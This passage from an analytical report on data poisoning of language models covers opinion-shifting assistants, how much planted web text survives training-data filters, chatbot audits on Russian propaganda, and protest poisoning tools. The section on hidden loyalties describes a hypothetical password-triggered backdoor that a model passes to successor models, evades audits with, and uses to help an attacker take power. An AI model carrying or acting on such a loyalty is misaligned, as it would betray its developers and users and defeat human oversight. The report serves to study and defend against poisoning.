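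Slanted writing tools also affect opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue for one side. The sentences these people wrote were about twice as likely to support that side as those of a control group. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, which are small effects by the usual conventions. Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

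Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports a larger follow-up with 2,582 participants by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first experiment, opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. In the second experiment, warning people in advance didn't reduce the effect. Neither experiment tested whether the effect lasts.

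*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the comparison that poisoning requires, because its control group used a neutral chatbot. In the study, 299 Americans divided a city budget among four services, discussed it with a chatbot and then revised it. After talking to a conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to a liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points. Participants who recognised the bias didn't seem to resist it more. However, the money was imaginary, and almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion.

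People can follow a large share of the advice they get in simple tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased system's answer. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time. People have little reason to defend a guess about faces, so the figure could be much lower for drug doses. Advice may not need good reasons behind it to be followed, though, since in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people followed moral advice just as readily when it came without an argument.

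One experiment with real money found no clear effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied 572 people, some of whom decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who discussed it with a chatbot gave £25.80 on average, and those who had no advice gave £30.40. The difference wasn't statistically significant, even though people trusted the chatbot much more than others trusted a human adviser. But the reported figures imply a 95% interval from about £10 less to £1 more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a meaningful effect.

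The chatbot in that study had no instruction to push donations up or down, so the result provides little evidence about a deliberate slant. The study did find the same mismatch between a model's answers to direct questions and its behavior in actual use. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70.

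None of these experiments used a poisoned model, and the slants they tested were usually far stronger than a diffuse effect would be. In the social media study, 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions took the intended side. If poisoning gave only one user in 50 that kind of help, the average shift would fall from about 0.2 standard deviations to 0.004, and a study would need almost a million people in each group to detect it with 80% power. If every user got slightly slanted help instead, the effect would depend on how people respond to weak slants, which these studies didn't measure.

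### Whether small harms add up

*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* makes the common argument that even a small bias can matter when it is spread across billions of daily interactions. The formula's multiplication relies on the same idea. It gives the correct average total as long as each error causes a fixed amount of harm, even if the errors are correlated, but correlation changes how far the actual total can be from that average. If 2,000 changed actions are expected and they occur independently, the actual number will usually be within about 90 of 2,000. An attack with a 1% chance of changing 200,000 actions and a 99% chance of changing none has the same average, but an insurer would treat it very differently.

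Checking one answer against another also works much less well if both contain the same error. Suppose someone asks three chatbots, each wrong 2% of the time, and follows the majority. The majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time if the chatbots' errors are independent, but 2% of the time if all three learned the same falsehood from the same web pages. Similarly, error correction in the capital-city game improved the picks overall, but false picks still rose because the poison had pushed several answers in the same direction.

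Elections are the usual example of harms that don't simply add up. Suppose a chatbot persuades 3,000 people to switch from candidate A to candidate B. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin shifts by 6,000 votes toward B. This changes the winner if A would have won by 5,000 votes, but not if A would have won by 7,000.

Before the vote, however, nobody knows the margin. If every result from a 100,000-vote win for A to a 100,000-vote win for B is equally likely, the chance of changing the winner is 6,000/200,000, or 3%. Halving the number of switches would halve the chance. Adding up small effects is therefore reasonable for a forecast, even though the eventual harm is all or nothing.

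The hospital experiment is a rare test of whether one user's answers affect other people. Chen and colleagues compared two groups of patients without the chatbot, those whose doctors also saw patients with it and those whose doctors didn't. The two groups' treatment didn't differ, so the total effect seems to have been the sum of the effects on individual patients. But where doctors did see chatbot users, these made up fewer than one in ten of their patients, and doctors might change their habits if most patients used the chatbot.

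People also catch errors, which lowers a. In the same experiment, the effects were largely absent among doctors who emphasised strict authority over patients. User reports could eventually lead a developer to the problem, but a diffuse effect produces few distinctive reports. Suppose a clean model gives 20,000 bad answers to a million questions, the poisoned one gives 40,000, and one bad answer in 10,000 leads to a complaint. The developer can then expect four complaints instead of two.

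Careful checking of important decisions creates a problem for the formula, because the errors that cost most may be the ones people act on least. Suppose half of all changed answers would cost $10 and people act on 19% of them, while the other half would cost $1,000 and people act on 1%. The average share acted on is 10% and the average cost is $505, which multiply to $50.50 per changed answer. The correct figure is $5.95:

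½ × 0.19 × $10 + ½ × 0.01 × $1,000 = $5.95

It is safer to calculate the harm for each level of severity separately and then add the results.

A few very costly errors can still account for almost all the harm. Suppose that 1,990 of the 2,000 changed actions cost $10 each, nine cost $10,000 each and one costs $5 million. That one action makes up 98% of the total cost. A reviewer who examines a random 100 of the actions has about a 60% chance of seeing only $10 errors, although the average cost is $2,555. In such a case, even a precise count of bad answers would be almost useless as a measure of harm.

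### Hidden loyalties

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from Forethought, is about an extreme version of uneven severity. Forethought, which studies the risks of advanced AI, is most concerned about an attacker who gives a model a hidden loyalty to some person or group. Forethought argues that once AI systems do nearly all the work of developing new AI, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. In this scenario, every system from the company that built the model, including ones far more capable than people, would eventually serve the attacker, and together they could seize power.

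The loyalty could be active all the time or only after the model receives a password. Someone could insert the password into a company's code, and copies of the model could then pass it to one another. In another variant, the password only removes the model's safety restrictions, and an insider could then use the model to plant a loyalty in later models. All of these attacks can succeed without producing many bad answers, so N × f × Δ could be close to zero until the harm occurs.

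Forethought calls the note rough and says the danger applies to much more capable systems. In January 2026 it judged that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty by testing a model's behaviour, but that this could change as models get better at hiding things. The case for working on the problem early is fairly good, because defences take time to develop and nobody could learn from a successful attack of this kind and try again.

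The note doesn't give the probabilities needed to judge whether it is the gravest risk. The attack succeeds only if the loyalty survives training, escapes audits, passes to later models and brings the attacker to power. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the attack has about a 6% chance of success, but at 5% per step the chance falls to about one in 160,000.

Ranking attacks only by their worst outcome ignores this difference and fails to separate many attacks, because a tilt in medical advice or control software can also have a terrible worst case. Ranking by expected harm can depend on probabilities too small to estimate reliably. Suppose a diffuse effect is certain to cost $10 million and a successful hidden loyalty would cost the equivalent of $100 trillion. The loyalty then has the greater expected harm if its probability is above one in ten million.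 Since nobody can reliably estimate a probability that small, neither a precise ranking nor confidence that the risk is negligible is justified.

Which attacks to prevent also depends on what else an attacker could do. Forethought suspects that AI companies don't yet reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with a different one. An attacker able to do that could openly train a disloyal copy and swap it in, which would probably be easier than poisoning the data. Better screening of training data would then do little to reduce the risk of a hidden loyalty until the company had also secured the finished model.

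## How much planted text reaches training sets, and what has been observed

Most experiments so far put poison directly into the training data, but much of what an outside attacker posts on the web never reaches it. Estimating the real threat therefore requires combining the effect measured in the laboratory with the chance that planted text reaches the training set.

For a single attempt, the expected effect is the laboratory effect multiplied by the chance that the attempt gets in. If an attacker instead makes n small attempts, each with a chance p of getting in, about n × p poisoned documents reach the training set, and experiments with that many documents indicate the likely effect. This distinction matters because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiment, but 100 were not.

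### Comments under other people's pages

Graf and colleagues estimated p for text posted in public comment sections. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with their own on copies of the pages, then processed the copies with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

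| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes basic rules, for instance on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, so the overall chance is

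0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the small difference doesn't affect the argument. For comparison, Wikipedia, which earlier poisoning research targeted, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The attack is harder than the comparison with Wikipedia suggests. To affect 0.13% of all pages, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments. Common Crawl's monthly releases contain roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). If 3.4% of those have comments, the attacker would have to post on about 68 million pages. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of the pages with comments accepted them without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the affected share would fall to about 0.03%,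 less than half of Wikipedia's.

The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words. If a typical page has 750 words, one comment on each of the full 0.13% of pages would give a poison rate of only about 0.007% of the text. That is still within the 0.001% to 0.1% range that shifted brand preferences in the same researchers' models.

Graf and colleagues argue that an attacker could get 250 poisoned pages into a training set by trying to poison between 100,000 and a million pages. But the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, and a 37-word comment is perhaps 50 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same backdoor.

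Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison much more effectively than others. When the researchers tried this, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, a trigger phrase in 6.7%, and claims that one company is better than its rival in 65.3%. Plausible opinions, the usual material for a diffuse effect, therefore seem much more likely to survive rewriting than the odd strings used in many backdoor experiments.

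Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load. When they reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but the advertisements sat in separate frames that text extraction ignores. The little text that appeared came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

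The 0.13% estimate applies to one crawler and one set of filters. Developers of commercial models may collect and filter text differently, and spam protection on real sites would block some comments that the simulation let through.

### Propaganda in real training data

Propaganda gives some idea of what reaches training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb, a large open training dataset, for articles from state media. These made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. Over the same period, the share of those pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. The last jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers, so the state media text in the dataset became more one-sided even though the amount of propaganda did not grow much.

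State media supply a far larger share of the pages in languages with little web text, including 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. The state-controlled outlets include American government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia, so these figures don't measure any one country's propaganda. A publisher with a tiny share of the English web can supply a large share of the text in a smaller language.

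The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, is closer to deliberate poisoning. The Decoder reported that it published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Many researchers suspect that its real target is AI systems. DFRLab found only 37 of its English-language articles in the Common Crawl archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Their share of the text on a narrow subject, such as a rumour about one Ukrainian official, could be much larger.

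Text in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, and the model completed it almost word for word. The article, which repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, had at least 17 copies in Common Crawl. In the same test, the model didn't reproduce text from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from its main site. Common Crawl saved many sites from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, as empty pages because their text loads only in a browser.

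DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is fair only in the sense that some propaganda got in. A model that can reproduce an article won't necessarily present its claims as true when a user asks a question. The failed test for Doppelgänger doesn't prove that Meta's filters removed its pages, since a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. Meta's model was too old to test for the Pravda network, because its training data end in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared.

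Developers can exclude known propaganda sites, but this filters out only some of the propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other outlets under EU sanctions. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda outlets missed most of the documents that supported these narratives, because mainstream sites carried such claims too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia has also cited the Pravda network's pages as sources.

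### Audits of chatbots

The best-known evidence that the Pravda network affects chatbots comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports NewsGuard's first audit, which tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. NewsGuard ran a smaller test with five stories in January 2026, which Pplware described in *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*.

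Other audits used different questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly, from two countries, and collected 416 answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard of how six chatbots handled recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. The British think tank Demos tested five models on stories from a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, according to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*.

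| Audit | Date | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | March 2025 | 15 stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 13 prompts, obscure and well known | 5% |
| NewsGuard, in Pplware | January 2026 | Five stories from the Pravda network | 50% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 stories | About 25%, including muddled answers |
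| Demos, in Lasi.lv | July 2026 | 50 stories from another outlet | 16.6% |

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Five of Alyukov and colleagues' prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned famous falsehoods that reputable media had debunked. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were responses to the first ten prompts, which covered obscure claims. Those 34 were about 11% of the answers to the ten prompts, and most of them didn't support the false claim.

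Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search turns up whatever exists. They found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models, and point out that it republishes pro-Kremlin material wholesale instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps whether or not it means to, so data voids and manipulation can both be part of the explanation.

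NewsGuard's own results also depend heavily on the stories it picks. In the same month that chatbots repeated half of the Pravda stories, they repeated just over 28% of ten false claims from the news in general, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Scoring also differs between tests. Alyukov and colleagues say the 2025 audit counted answers as repeating a false claim even when they mentioned it only to flag it as disinformation. Because each test used so few stories, and the chatbots differed, it isn't possible to tell from these figures whether chatbots are getting better or worse.

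Chatbots' answers can also vary by language. Journalists asked Microsoft's Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school. Pplware reports that Copilot correctly rejected the rumour in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian.

None of these percentages is the Δ in the harm formula, because no audit compared a chatbot with a matched clean model, and chatbots accept some false premises even without poisoning. The audits also don't measure f. If one prompt in 100,000 concerned such a story, a billion prompts would produce 3,300 false answers at NewsGuard's 2025 rate and 500 at the academic audit's rate. NPR and NewsGuard did compare chatbots with web search, which people would otherwise use. The chatbots challenged falsehoods more often than the first page of ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did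 worse.

### Learned in training or found by search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false claim in an answer may come from a page the chatbot has just read, which isn't data poisoning as defined at the start. A developer can block a site from search results immediately, but changing what a model has learned requires more training. DFRLab's claim that only a complete retrain would work is too strong, since further training weakened several planted behaviours in the experiments described earlier.

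In most of the Pravda cases, the chatbots appear to have found the planted text through web search rather than training. eNCA's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn* reports that six chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 audit accepted the false premise of the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and that many of their answers cited Pravda articles. Fact-checkers had debunked the rumour only the month before, so the models had almost certainly not learned it in pretraining. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". All six chatbots in the NPR test had web access, and Demos found models citing the sanctioned outlet's pages as sources.

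Search results can shift a model's answers without any change to the model. Li and colleagues supplied state media articles to models answering questions about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media published the articles, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

The best evidence for an effect through training comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, which are probably the more relevant group for a diffuse effect.

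They then trained Llama-2-13b, an older open model, on additional state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model, without using search, answered Chinese prompts about politics more favourably to the government than the original model did in nearly 80% of comparisons. When human raters compared commercial models' answers to the same prompt in Chinese and English, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time.

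The result from commercial models is what one would expect if state media had influenced them through training, but it can't isolate that cause because Chinese and English text differ in many other ways, including what people feel free to write. A comparison across 37 countries found a similar pattern where the press is less free, though the researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Even if state media did influence the models, that would be data poisoning only if a government published the articles in order to change models, and most were presumably written for people.

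### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly. Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures in barely visible ways so that image generators trained on them learn false associations. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a model's response to a particular prompt. Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, invites website owners to feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers in the hope of damaging language models.

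Neither project seems to have published a measured effect on a deployed model. Nightshade's results come from models the researchers poisoned themselves. The number of participants in such a campaign doesn't show how much of their material survives filtering. Filters may remove obvious garbage, and developers who notice it can exclude the sites that serve it.

If such a campaign worked, the protesters couldn't choose whom it harmed. DFRLab expects smaller developers to be the most exposed to poisoned public data, because they rely more on public crawls and often filter less rigorously. A student using a free model could receive faulty code even though the large company that provoked the protest had removed the poisoned data. Subtle errors would be worse than gibberish because users would be less likely to notice them.

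### What would prove harm to a deployed model

In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, but this is only a partial precedent because Tay learned from conversations after its release. Researchers do not seem to have publicly shown measurable harm from deliberate poisoning of the training data for any large language model now in use. The lack of a public case is weak evidence of safety, since outsiders can't inspect most training sets and small, diffuse effects are hard to detect.

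To prove such a case, an investigator would need to find the planted text in the data the developer trained on and show that someone put it there to influence models. The effect would have to appear with web search switched off. The strongest test would be to compare the model with matched models trained without the planted text. Proving harm would also require evidence that people acted on the changed answers.

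Since only the developer could do most of this, outsiders need a weaker test. They could ask a model, without web search, about false stories that a network planted before the model's training data were collected and about equally obscure false stories that nobody published, then compare how often it endorses each kind. If it endorsed 20% of the planted stories and 10% of the unpublished ones, detecting the difference would take about 200 stories of each kind, according to the formula for comparing two proportions. Testing an older model, trained before the planting began, would help rule out that the planted stories were simply more believable. The largest audit of the Pravda network so far, by Demos, used 50 stories from a different outlet.
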